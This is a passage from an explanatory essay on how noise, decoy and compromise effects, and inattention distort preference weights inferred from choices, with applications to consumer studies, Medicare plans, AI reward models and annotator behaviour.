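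Hess and Rose disputed the interpretation. A shared multiplier makes all of a person's weights rise and fall together, but a model whose weights vary and are allowed to correlate can already represent that pattern without a separate scale. They argued that if adding a scale improves the fit, this doesn't show that the scale measures noise. The fit probably improves because multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution of weights, with longer tails and a lopsided shape.

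Hess and Rose tested whether a better fit from adding a random scale is evidence of varying noise, using 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in time and cost. With bell-curve weights, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307 points for one extra parameter, which researchers would normally take as overwhelming evidence of varying noise. Hess and Rose then gave both the weights and the scale lognormal distributions, which are lopsided and never cross zero. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so adding the scale could no longer change the shape of the distribution. The log-likelihood rose by less than 3 points, which they attributed to simulation error. The lognormal model without a separate scale also fitted better than the bell-curve model with one.

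Hess and Rose are right about what choices can identify, and Fiebig and colleagues had conceded much of the point in a footnote, where they call the two kinds of model "just different ways of specifying the distribution of coefficient heterogeneity". The ten datasets still show that a person's weights tend to be large together or small together, more than the usual bell curves allow. This could be because some people's choices are noisier or because some people care more about every feature of a pizza, and we can't tell which by finding a better-fitting model. A pizza company doesn't need to know which to forecast its sales, but someone who wants to say how much fresh ingredients matter to a particular customer does.

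The ratio of two weights can also change with the model fitted to the same choices, as it did with the Danish data. When Hess and Rose gave everyone the same weights and the same scale, an hour of travel time was worth about 38 kroner. When they let scale vary but kept the ratio of the weights equal for everyone, the value fell to under 9 kroner.

### Remedies and what they assume

The easiest remedy is to report trade-off ratios and make no claims about the size of individual weights. This works for one person whose noise is steady. But ratios become erratic when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If price barely affects someone's choices, a small error in the price weight can double or triple the estimated value of everything else.

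#### Making the weights sum to one

Dividing each weight by the total also removes the scale. The steady and the noisy reader then both get 0.67 for accuracy and 0.33 for brevity. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Missing Coefficients* to personalise AI models. They start with a library of models, each trained to do well on one criterion, and blend them using weights inferred from a user's choices between pairs of outputs. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one lets them estimate the temperature separately. After making 100 choices each, simulated users preferred the personalised blend to an equal blend in 92 percent of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77 percent for image captions and 64 percent for stories.

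A blend depends only on the proportions of the weights, so discarding their overall size does not affect it. The method is riskier for comparing people, because it assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total. A user who is half as concerned about everything is therefore mistaken for a noisy user with ordinary concerns. Because no weight can be negative, the method also cannot represent a reader who dislikes length. The shares also depend on the units. If the panel had graded brevity from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 5, each unit of brevity would count for half as much, and the two readers' shares would become 0.8 and 0.2. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by standardising each criterion first.

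#### Explaining the noise with recorded facts

Hess and Rose make an exception for models in which scale depends on something the analyst has recorded about the person or the question. Davis and colleagues write the scale in such a model as α = exp(γz), where z might be 1 for questions in the second half of a survey and 0 for the rest. If γ comes out at −0.3, the scale in the second half is 0.74 times that in the first, and the analyst concludes that respondents got tired. This assumes that z affects the noise but not tastes, which is reasonable when z is the position of a question, at least if the analyst randomized the order, but much less so when z is age or education. Older respondents might have smaller weights on every feature of a phone because they find the questions harder or because they don't care much about phones.

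#### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) stress in *Time Will Tell* that, without assumptions about the noise, choices don't even reveal which of two options a person prefers, let alone the size of a weight. For example, a reader might favour answer A by one unit of utility on 70 occasions out of 100, and favour B by three units on the other 30. The reader usually picks A, so a logit model will rank A higher, but the average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, in favour of B. The logit model gets this wrong because it assumes that the noise is symmetric around the average gap.

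Assumptions about noise can determine a study's conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by the economists Buschena and Zilberman of choices between gambles. When they assumed equal noise throughout, Buschena and Zilberman found that their data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. When they let the noise vary, the alternatives did no better.

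The proposed solution is to record how long people take to choose. Psychology experiments have repeatedly found that people decide faster when the options are further apart in utility. The reader in the example would pick B quickly, because B's utility is far higher on those occasions, and would pick A slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if A is chosen more often and the choices of B are not too fast, then A has the higher average utility whatever the shape of the noise. To check this, the analyst counts the choices made up to each moment. If B's count is never higher than A's, the person likes A at least as much as B. In the example, B's count is higher early on, so the analyst draws no conclusion.

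If the noise is also assumed to be symmetric, response times can rank the *sizes* of utility gaps, even when some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, and the average utility gap is m. The gap is below zero in the 20 percent of choices where B wins, so by symmetry it is above 2m in another 20 percent. Because larger gaps produce faster choices, these are the fastest quarter of the A choices. The slowest time in that quarter is therefore how long this person takes when the gap is 2m. More noise changes the quantile at which the analyst finds this time, but not the time itself. The analyst can repeat the calculation for another pair, and the pair with the longer time has the smaller average gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published this work in 2021 with an application to real data, and reported "remarkable prediction accuracy".

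Response times are a real advance on choices alone because they replace untestable assumptions about noise with a regularity that psychologists have documented for decades. They still don't supply a common unit for different people. Suppose we double all of someone's utilities, along with the noise, and assume that each gap now takes as long as half that gap did before. The choices and times stay the same. To conclude that one reader cares more than another, the analyst has to assume that equal gaps take both readers equally long, but some people simply decide faster. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to group preferences in surveys, where it can indicate that a standard analysis may be inadequate.

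#### Strength of preference in reward models

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models without comparing response times between fast and slow annotators. It sorts comparisons into batches within which times should be comparable, such as those by a single annotator, and ranks each batch from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to predict the annotators' choices and to give larger score gaps to pairs decided faster. For a batch with one comparison, this reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In tests with artificial data and simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it.

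Real annotators have to read the answers before choosing, and long answers take longer to read regardless of how strongly the annotator prefers one. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping texts of similar complexity, which should help. In their experiments with language models, they measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response time. This brings back some of the original problem, because annotators also disagree more about pairs that are hard to judge. Developers could instead ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, but this takes extra effort, and people may not judge the strength of their own preferences well.

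### Temperature in reward models

A standard reward model fixes the scale of the noise in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a broader family of reward models, and one condition for this case is that the noise scale equals 1. If the annotators' noise has a different scale, training rescales the scores to compensate.

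Suppose annotators label a pair correctly 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, they would be right only 75 percent of the time. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the log-odds halve from 2.2 to 1.1. Doubling the temperature therefore has the same effect on the labels as halving every difference in reward. If hurried annotators have the same values as careful ones but twice the temperature, a reward model trained on their labels should rank answers in the same order, with gaps half as large. The smaller gaps do no harm when developers only use the scores to pick the best of several answers, but they can matter in reinforcement learning, where developers weigh the reward against a penalty.

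A temperature that varies between topics is worse than one that is uniformly high. Annotators may find it easy to compare two birthday greetings and hard to compare two explanations of a drug interaction. If the temperature is 1 for greetings and 2 for drug interactions, equally important differences in quality produce score gaps of 2.2 and 1.1 respectively. The reward model will then penalize a medical error half as much as an equally important flaw in a greeting, although the annotators never said the error mattered less.

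When annotators are pooled, a reward model leans towards the consistent ones, who aren't necessarily the most careful or expert. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is consistent, while one who tries to check the facts will sometimes get them wrong and look noisy. A developer may not be able to detect such differences between annotators in the data, since an average of 63 percent for the longer answer could come from two readers with opposite tastes or from many with the same mild one. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ and give only pairwise preferences, no finite dataset identifies how preferences are distributed among them. That requires rankings of at least three answers, which can show things that separate pairs can't, such as whether the people who put the longest answer first also put the shortest one last.

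## Decoys, compromises and the other options on offer

Premise 2 is that the weight on an attribute does not depend on which options are on offer. The logit model has this premise built in, because it computes each option's total from that option's own attributes. Its predictions therefore satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding answer C does not change the odds of choosing A over B.

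*Regularity* is a weaker condition than independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. It holds in any group whose members each have a fixed ranking and pick the highest option available, however much their rankings differ. Independence can fail in such a group, so its failure may mean that the model is too simple even though the people are consistent. But if regularity fails, some people's rankings must have changed with the menu.

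### Three effects of a third option

A *context effect* occurs when the other options on offer change the relative preference for two options. In the oldest example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the operator adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color.

| On offer | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, according to the logit model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
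| All three, as anyone would expect | 50% | 25% | 25% |

This is the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it. It breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds of car against red bus go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. It doesn't break regularity, and no driver has changed their mind. But an analyst who fits a logit model to the last row will find a utility gap of 0.69 between the car and the red bus, compared with zero in the first row, and will attribute it to something cars have more of, such as comfort. McFadden knew about the problem from the start, and later models such as the nested logit reduce it by letting similar options share some of their noise.

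The *compromise effect* is a gain for an option that becomes the middle one. In 1992 Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, showed students pages from a shop catalogue with either two or three Minolta cameras:

| On offer | Basic camera, $170 | Mid-range camera, $240 | Top camera, $470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 50% | 50% | – |
| Three cameras | 22% | 57% | 21% |

The odds of choosing the mid-range camera over the basic one rose from 1:1 to 2.6:1, so independence fails again. A compromise effect need not violate regularity, although here the mid-range camera's share did rise a little. The similarity effect would have lowered the odds, since the top camera should have taken most of its buyers from the mid-range model, the one most like it. Simonson and Tversky showed that, under plausible conditions, buyers with fixed tastes would also switch mostly from the mid-range model.

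The third effect has attracted the most research. Suppose two products have marks for quality and for cheapness. Product A gets 4 for quality and 3 for cheapness, and product B gets 3 and 4. A third product, the *decoy*, gets 3.5 and 3. It costs the same as A and is worse, so A *dominates* it. B doesn't dominate it, because the decoy is of higher quality than B. The shares here are invented:

| On offer | A | B | Decoy |
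|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and the decoy | 60% | 38% | 2% |

This is the *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, in which an option gains when a similar but clearly inferior one is added. When the effect is strong enough to raise A's total share, as it is here, it breaks regularity as well as independence. At least 10 people in 100 must be choosing B when the decoy is absent and A when it is present.

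### How a decoy becomes a wrong weight

A leads B by one unit on quality, and B leads A by one unit on cheapness, so the utility gap between them is the quality weight minus the cheapness weight. When only A and B are on offer, the odds are even, so the log-odds are 0 and the analyst concludes that the weights are equal. With the decoy present, the odds are 60 to 38 in A's favor, so the log-odds are 0.46 and the analyst concludes that quality weighs 0.46 more than cheapness. If other questions have put the weight on cheapness at 1, a unit of quality now seems to be worth 1.46 units of cheapness instead of 1, even though neither product has changed and nobody has learned anything new about either of them.

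The decoy's own share creates another problem. The decoy is only half a unit lower in quality than A, yet people prefer A by 30 to 1. To reproduce that, the logit model needs a quality weight of 6.8, and a cheapness weight of about 6.3 to keep the gap at 0.46. These weights fit all three shares exactly, but they also predict that 97 percent of people would give up half a unit of cheapness for an extra unit of quality. Real buyers would probably be split on that trade.

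Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) stated this difficulty in general terms in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, the paper that introduced the attraction effect. If nobody ever picks the decoy over A, the decoy must be infinitely far below A on the utility scale. But some people would pick the decoy over B, and some pick B over A, so those two distances are finite, and no single scale can fit all three distances.

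### The original experiments

In 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted. Huber and colleagues set out to refute it by asking 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described on two attributes. Some groups saw only two options, and others also saw a decoy near one of them. Forty-four percent chose the first car when there was no decoy, and 66 percent chose it when there was a decoy that it dominated.

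The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The options the decoys favoured had won 56 percent of choices with the decoys and won 53 percent without them. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers. That is plausible, but the stronger evidence still comes from comparisons between groups.

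They suggested several mechanisms. A decoy with an even worse value on A's weak attribute may stretch the range of that attribute, so A's shortfall looks smaller. Or people may compare options two at a time, in which case A clearly beats the decoy and B doesn't. In the second case, the weights on the attributes needn't change, but the analyst would still infer a higher weight on quality, because the logit model can account for the extra choices of A only through the weights.

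Simonson extended the work to compromises in 1989, in experiments that Simonson and Tversky later reanalysed. In one, people chose between two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion and the other lasting 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. The 12-hour battery was chosen by 57 percent. Its share rose to 66 percent in a second group, which also saw a 10-hour battery marked as unavailable, and fell to 40 percent in a third group, which instead saw an unavailable 16-hour battery. All three groups could choose from the same two batteries, but most people in the second and third groups chose whichever was in the middle of their list.

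In one of Simonson and Tversky's 22 experiments, people studied five microwave ovens from a catalogue and then chose among two or three of them. When the options were a small Emerson and a larger Panasonic, each at 35 percent off, 43 percent chose the Panasonic and 57 percent the Emerson. When the options also included a second, slightly larger Panasonic at only 10 percent off, 60 percent chose the first Panasonic and 27 percent the Emerson. Both groups had already read about all the ovens, so the third option gave them no new information.

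They explained the compromise effect by loss aversion. People mind a disadvantage more than they enjoy an equal advantage, and the middle option has only small disadvantages. With price and quality, though, the aversion to extremes usually applied only to quality. Between a $40 Emerson cassette recorder and a $150 Sony, people split 51 to 49. When a $65 Sony was added, 9 percent chose the Emerson, 48 percent the $65 Sony and 43 percent the $150 Sony. The log-odds of choosing the $150 Sony over the Emerson rose from about 0 to about 1.6, more than three times the shift in the invented decoy example. An analyst would infer from the first dataset that the $150 Sony's quality just about justified its price, and from the second that buyers cared far more about quality than about money.

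### Numbers, pictures and tastes

The attraction effect was a favourite of textbooks and popular books by the 2000s, but in the 38 studies reported in *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) mostly failed to find it outside tables of numbers. They let people taste Kool-Aid, with a diluted version as the decoy. They also showed people apples and oranges beside a bruised apple or a mouldy orange, and apartments with photographs of the view. None of the 27 studies in which people could see, touch or taste at least one attribute produced a significant attraction effect, and one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The attraction effect did appear in four of five tests with purely numerical options. They also tried to reproduce five published demonstrations with realistic products, including two of Simonson and Tversky's, and failed each time.

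Their most informative studies changed only how the information was presented. When people chose between gambles and read the chance of winning as a percentage, a decoy doubled the share who chose the riskier gamble. When they saw the same chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the decoy had no effect. Yang and Lynn independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no effect with pictures or verbal descriptions, for example when people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite with a lesser brand of either drink as the decoy.

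Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option dominates the decoy and regard the decoy as inferior. If people see the decoy as a rival, some will choose it over the option it resembles, as happened with the blue bus. This is a fair criticism of some of the studies, because 13 percent of people chose the decoy hotel room and 10 percent chose one of the decoy jelly beans. But it can't explain the results for the gambles on the wheel, where almost nobody chose the decoy and the effect still vanished.

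A better account of the failures came from Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*. They distinguished visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the size of a bottle, from those that people perceive as kinds, such as a colour or a typeface. In their first experiment, people chose between a large and a small bottle of olive oil from a photograph, and the decoy was a large bottle that was partly empty. In another, people chose a company logo in one of two typefaces, and the decoy was one of the logos with badly spaced letters. The decoy helped the large bottle and hurt the logo it resembled:

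| Study | What people saw | Share of the dominating option without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick and colleagues, gambles | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Frederick and colleagues, gambles | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Frederick and colleagues, televisions | Ratings of the picture | 33% | 57% |
| Frederick and colleagues, televisions | Photographs of the picture | 53% | 35% |
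| Frederick and colleagues, grape Kool-Aid | Tasted samples | 53% | 39% |
| Brendl and colleagues, olive oil | Bottles of different sizes | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Brendl and colleagues, logos | Different typefaces | 55% | 46% |
| Brendl and colleagues, arrow signs | Different colours | 40.3% | 31.5% |

A decoy that hurts the option it resembles produces a *repulsion effect*. The effects for the photographed televisions and the Kool-Aid narrowly missed statistical significance, and the television result did not recur in a larger study. The evidence from the logos and signs is stronger. Each of those experiments had about 2,000 people or more, and only 1.5 percent picked the decoy logo and 0.2 percent the decoy sign, so people evidently saw that it was inferior. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people group the two similar options together and think less of one because of the flaw in the other.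 Their distinction does not explain everything, since the shaded wheel also shows an amount.

Hasan and colleagues then ran the largest systematic test of how the display changes the decoy effect, with 2,293 people, six products and 24 combinations of format, layout and order. The two main options took turns dominating the decoy, so without an effect the dominating option would have won half of the choices between them. It won 62 percent when people saw numbers and 58 percent when they saw bar graphs, close to the 61 percent implied by the invented shares of 60 and 38. The effect was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations, but in only 11 when the analysis covered just three products with newly chosen values. It also depended on the order of the options. The dominating option won 61 or 66 percent when it stood between the decoy and its competitor, depending on which of those two came first,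 and only 56 or 57 percent when the competitor stood in the middle.

The attraction effect is real, and it is strongest when options are shown in a table with a number for each attribute, as in conjoint surveys. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) also cites studies that found context effects in field data. But in a shop or a conversation, an analyst can't assume that a decoy will have any effect, or that it will help the option it resembles.

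### What carries over to pairs

Most reward models learn from pairs, which have no third option, but options that people saw earlier can influence their choices in a similar way. Simonson and Tversky call this *background contrast*. They had everyone choose between the same two early-1990s computers, one with 80K more memory for $200 more. Beforehand, each person had made one choice between two other computers. Memory looked expensive in one group's earlier pair, at $300 for an extra 20K, and cheap in the other's, at $100 for an extra 460K. In the first group, 62 percent then chose the computer with more memory, compared with 32 percent in the second, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds.

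The same thing happened when the earlier choices were irrelevant to the value of the options. People chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or discs, and one participant would receive the gift they chose. After three pairs in which giving up a coupon gained them $5, people chose from pairs in which it gained them $10, and 73 percent took the gift with more cash. When the gain in the earlier pairs was $15, only 47 percent did.

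Annotators who compare AI answers may judge hundreds of pairs in a sitting. Shuffling the pairs stops any one from systematically influencing the next, but it doesn't change the overall mix of trade-offs that annotators see. If most pairs in a dataset offer a little more accuracy for a lot more length, every annotator gets used to that trade-off. Annotators with the same initial tastes might reveal a different weight on length if their pairs offered more accuracy for the same added length.

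Similarity can also distort weights inferred from choices between two options. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical drinks market in which buyers first decide whether they want a cola. Coke and 7-Up split the buyers evenly, and so do Coke and Sprite. A Bradley–Terry model must therefore give all three drinks the same score and predict an even split between 7-Up and Sprite. But people who want a lemon drink nearly always prefer 7-Up, which wins by 90 to 10. The same problem can arise with two drafts of an AI answer that are identical except for a spelling mistake. Almost everyone will pick the clean draft over the other, yet either draft might split the votes with an answer in a completely different style. An analyst will therefore infer a large weight on spelling from comparisons of near-identical drafts, but a small one from comparisons of very different answers.

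The blue-bus problem is especially severe for robots that learn from human demonstrations, because the options are movements and each movement has endless slight variations. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup past a laptop by one route on the left or by a hundred nearly identical routes on the right. A logit model that treats all 101 as separate options predicts that an indifferent person will go right 99 percent of the time. If the person then demonstrates the left route, the robot infers a strong preference for the left, although a coin toss between left and right would explain the choice just as well. In 2020 Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction that gives a movement less influence when many others are similar to it, so that a group of similar routes counts roughly as one option. Their model predicted people's choices better than the standard one did and led to more accurate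 inferences about what people wanted. The correction deals only with similarity and has no term for a decoy that makes a similar option more attractive.

### Rankings of several answers

Developers sometimes collect several comparisons at once. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses yield 36 pairs. Each pair counts in training as a comparison between two responses, although the annotator had seven others in view. Responses from the same model are often close variants, so a set of nine may well include a good answer and a slightly worse version of it.

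Whether such a version helps or hurts the good answer is an open question. Prose has no numbers attached, and in the experiments with tastes and typefaces the decoy either had no effect or hurt the better option. But length is a visible amount, like oil in a bottle, so if decoys work on AI answers, the effect is likely to show up with differences in length. Developers who want to know how annotators differ can't avoid the problem by going back to separate pairs, because they need rankings of three or more answers.

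A developer could instead use a model in which an option's total depends on the whole menu. Zhang and colleagues built a neural network of this kind and tested it on about 81,000 journeys by Londoners and 276,000 hotel bookings. It fitted both datasets better than the logit model. But a flexible model that scores each option separately, and so ignores context, achieved about four fifths of that improvement on the London journeys and about half on the hotel bookings. Context effects in those choices were detectable, but nonlinear or interacting tastes mattered at least as much.

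### AI models that choose from a list

AI models now make many of the judgments people used to make, and those judgments can also depend on which options are offered. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial model called Jev, which takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They sent it almost 300,000 requests, mostly to classify customers' messages by what the customer wanted. For each message, they measured the odds of the correct label against the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label.

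Every kind of added label shifted the log-odds, typically by between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with about 0.16 between repeats of the same request. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most a thousandth of the probability, shifted them by at least 0.20. Longer lists caused larger shifts. With 255 labels the shift reached about 1, enough to move a probability of 0.70 as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.86.

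The direction of the result fits the similarity effect. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it, which favoured the correct answer by 0.10 on average. An attraction effect would have favoured the wrong answer, and Rajput and colleagues reject that prediction. But they didn't include a true decoy, which is a worse version of another option, such as a half-empty bottle beside a full one. Their added label only resembled another label, so attraction had little chance to appear. Classifying messages also has right answers, unlike a judgement of preference.

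For most users these shifts would be minor, since one extra label changed the model's top choice for only 5 or 6 percent of the banking messages, or 15 percent when that label paraphrased the wrong answer. They matter more to anyone who treats the probabilities as facts about the options. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label made the scores almost independent of the list, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often, so comparing the options seems to have helped it choose well.

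Rajput and colleagues also tested two smaller models. One scored each label separately, and its odds barely moved when they added another label. The other had the whole list in its prompt, and its odds moved by 0.7 to 1.1. A standard reward model resembles the first because it scores one response at a time, so its scores satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives even if the annotators' choices did not. If a decoy or an earlier pair swayed the annotators, the reward model can only treat that effect as part of the response's quality, whatever the response is compared with. An AI judge that compares several answers in one prompt resembles the second model, and how it ranks two of them may depend on the others.

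### Mistake or preference?

The similarity effect needn't involve any mistake by the people choosing. The commuters and the cola drinkers know what they want, and the analyst needs a better model of how options substitute for each other.

Other context effects can be sensible too. People learned something about the market from the price of memory in the first pair of computers, and Simonson and Tversky agree that a shopper who has seen memory at a high price can reasonably treat a lower price as a bargain. Huber and colleagues mention a woman in a small town who won't buy a hat if the shop has another like it, because a neighbour might buy the other. Stocking a second copy of a hat therefore raises sales of a different hat. Like the guest who takes the smaller slice of cake, this buyer cares about something that depends on the other options, and an analyst who corrected for it would remove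 part of what she values.

The choices of microwaves and gifts are harder to defend. The people choosing ovens had already read about the third one, and the terms on earlier gifts don't change what a book coupon is worth. Few buyers would say they took the Panasonic because a similar oven had a smaller discount. These choices look like mistakes, but calling them mistakes depends on what the choosers knew and what reasons they would accept, which the choices alone don't show.

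Even when a mistake seems clear, the correct weight is less clear. Calling the shift of 0.46 an error implies that the choice without the decoy was right, but that choice may also have depended on the options shown. People who saw only a $40 recorder and a $150 recorder may not have known what a moderate sum would buy, and those who saw three may have chosen the middle one only because of its position. If someone takes the $40 recorder from one menu and the $150 recorder from the other, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves the two unranked. A shop that always stocks all three can forecast its sales from the three-recorder menu without deciding which weight is correct. An analyst who wants to say how much people value quality has to vary the menu and report how much the weight changes.

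## Options and attributes that the chooser overlooks

Premise 3, that the chooser considered every option and attribute in the model, can fail in two ways. A shopper may never notice the cereal on the bottom shelf, so it isn't in the shopper's *consideration set*, the options that a chooser takes into account. Or the shopper may compare two cereals without reading how much sugar they contain. Researchers who run choice surveys call this *attribute non-attendance*.

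### What inattention does to the weights

If people can overlook options, the probability of a choice is a sum over all the consideration sets the chooser might have had:

P(A) = Σ π(C) × P(A | C)

C is a consideration set, and π(C) is the probability that the chooser considered exactly the options in C. P(A | C) is the logit probability of choosing A from C, which is zero if A isn't in C. In the standard model, C is always the full menu.

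In the worked example, readers who see both AI answers choose A 69 percent of the time, because its total is 0.8 higher. Suppose an app displays B but hides A behind a button, and only half of the readers press it. The rest choose B, so A's share falls to 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.345, and its log-odds are −0.64. An analyst who assumes that everybody saw both answers will conclude that readers prefer B. A is the more accurate answer, and if the analyst already knows that brevity has a weight of 0.4, they will infer a weight of −0.24 for accuracy, as if readers disliked it.

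The sign flipped because the app always hid the more accurate answer. If it hid one of the two answers at random, A would win 59 percent of the time and the inferred gap would be 0.38, less than half the true gap but in the right direction. Inattention unrelated to the attributes mostly makes people look noisier, but if it depends on an attribute, it distorts the weight on that attribute in particular.

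When some choosers don't check an attribute, its inferred weight is too low. Suppose everyone sees both answers, but only 60 percent of readers check them for accuracy. When two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, those readers choose the better one 77 percent of the time and the others choose at random, so the better answer wins 66 percent of the time overall. The inferred weight on accuracy is then 0.67, whereas it would be 1.2 if everyone checked and 0 if nobody did.

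When some customers ignore the price, every other attribute looks more valuable. In the earlier example, a unit of accuracy was worth $4 a month. If 30 percent of customers ignore the price, the weight on price falls from 0.3 to about 0.21, and the same unit seems to be worth about $5.70.

### An experiment with known consideration sets

Analysts can rarely observe which options people considered. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) avoided this problem by controlling which options people saw. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among products from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the ten products, at random prices. They then picked one of each student's choices at random and gave the student that product and the rest of the $25 in cash.

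Dearer products were more likely to appear, as in a shop that puts its most profitable goods where customers will notice them. Each extra dollar raised the odds that a product was on the screen by about 16 percent. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then fitted several models to the choices:

| Model | Weight on price, per dollar | Appeal of one rarely shown product |
|---|---|---|
| Logit that assumes students saw all ten products | −0.054 | −1.41 |
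| Logit that uses the products students actually saw | −0.173 | 0.37 |
| Attention model, fitted by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 1.47 |
| Attention model, fitted by indirect inference | −0.157 | 0.61 |

The logit that assumed full attention made students seem less than a third as sensitive to price as they were, because expensive products were on the screen more often and students therefore chose them more often than they would have from a full display. The last column compares the rarely shown product with a reference product at the same price. The same logit estimated that students strongly disliked the rarely shown product, although those who saw it liked it slightly more than the reference product.

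The attention models used no information about what was on the screen. They came close to the right price weight, and they estimated the effect of price on attention at 0.137 and 0.133, against a true value of 0.15. Their estimates of the appeal of products that students seldom saw were much less precise, as the gap between 1.47 and 0.61 shows.

### Recovering attention from choices alone

The attention models work because inattention makes people respond asymmetrically to price changes. Suppose customers have insurance plan D and could switch to an equally good plan R. Customers who compare the two choose R half the time, or 60 percent of the time if R becomes $10 cheaper relative to D. But only 20 percent of customers compare the plans, and the rest stay with D by default. A $10 increase in D's price prompts more of them to compare.

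| | Customers who compare plans | Of those, share choosing R | R's share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| R cuts its price by $10 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| D raises its price by $10 | 30% | 60% | 18% |

If everyone compared plans, the two price changes would have the same effect. R's share is 1.5 times as high after D's increase as after R's cut, so the number of people comparing plans must have risen by half. An analyst can work this out without asking people what they looked at.

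The ratio gives only the proportional change in attention, since a rise from 40 to 60 percent would produce the same ratio as one from 20 to 30. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would start looking if D became expensive enough, and work back from that point. In the bookstore experiment no product was a default, so the model gave each product a separate chance of being noticed that depended on its own price. One of the two fitting methods, indirect inference, uses the asymmetries explicitly, first recording them with a flexible model of 119 parameters and then finding the attention and preference weights whose simulated choices reproduce them.

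This is a real achievement, but the method relies on several assumptions. People who notice a product must see all of its attributes and, when it comes to price, care only about differences between products. A product's price must not affect whether people notice its rivals, except in ways the analyst specifies beforehand. The other factors that make people notice a product must also be unrelated to the other factors that make them like it, which is doubtful when a friend recommended the product. The experiment met the assumptions about attention by design, because the researchers used the same kind of model to decide which products to show, so it demonstrates that the method works when the model of attention is right. The method also does not detect inattention that is unrelated to any attribute, because such inattention creates no asymmetry.

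Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also applied the method to Medicare Part D, a US programme in which older people choose among private insurance plans for prescription drugs. In their sample of 79,286 people, who each had about 12 plans to choose from, almost 94 percent kept the previous year's plan. A logit model can explain this only by assuming a high cost of getting used to a new plan, which it estimated at $1,224. A model that allowed for inattention reduced that estimate to $287. It also estimated that only 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and that the average person considered 1.97 plans. The weight on financial risk changed sign, from implying that older people liked risk in the logit model to implying that they disliked it in the attention model.

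One proposal is to move people to the cheapest plan unless they object. The logit model predicts that everyone would switch back, but the attention model predicts that 96 percent would stay. If the government moved only the people who would save more than the cost of changing plans, about a quarter of the sample would be moved, and they would gain an average of $479 each. Nobody recorded which plans these people looked at, so there is no benchmark like the one in the bookstore. But the raw data do show the expected asymmetry, with decisions to switch almost three times as sensitive to the current plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums.

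Attention is hard to separate from preference. Among the plans people considered, expected out-of-pocket costs had almost no weight, but people were more likely to consider plans with lower costs. Someone who rules out expensive plans before comparing the rest does care about cost, but an analyst who looked only at the final comparison would miss this.

### When a choice still reveals a preference

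When shoppers can overlook products, a purchase reveals no preference without an assumption about attention, since the shopper may have noticed only the product they bought. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) looked for the weakest assumption that would still let an analyst infer some preferences from choices. They assume that removing an option people haven't noticed doesn't change what they do notice. This holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, because removing a result from a later page leaves the first page unchanged, and for someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

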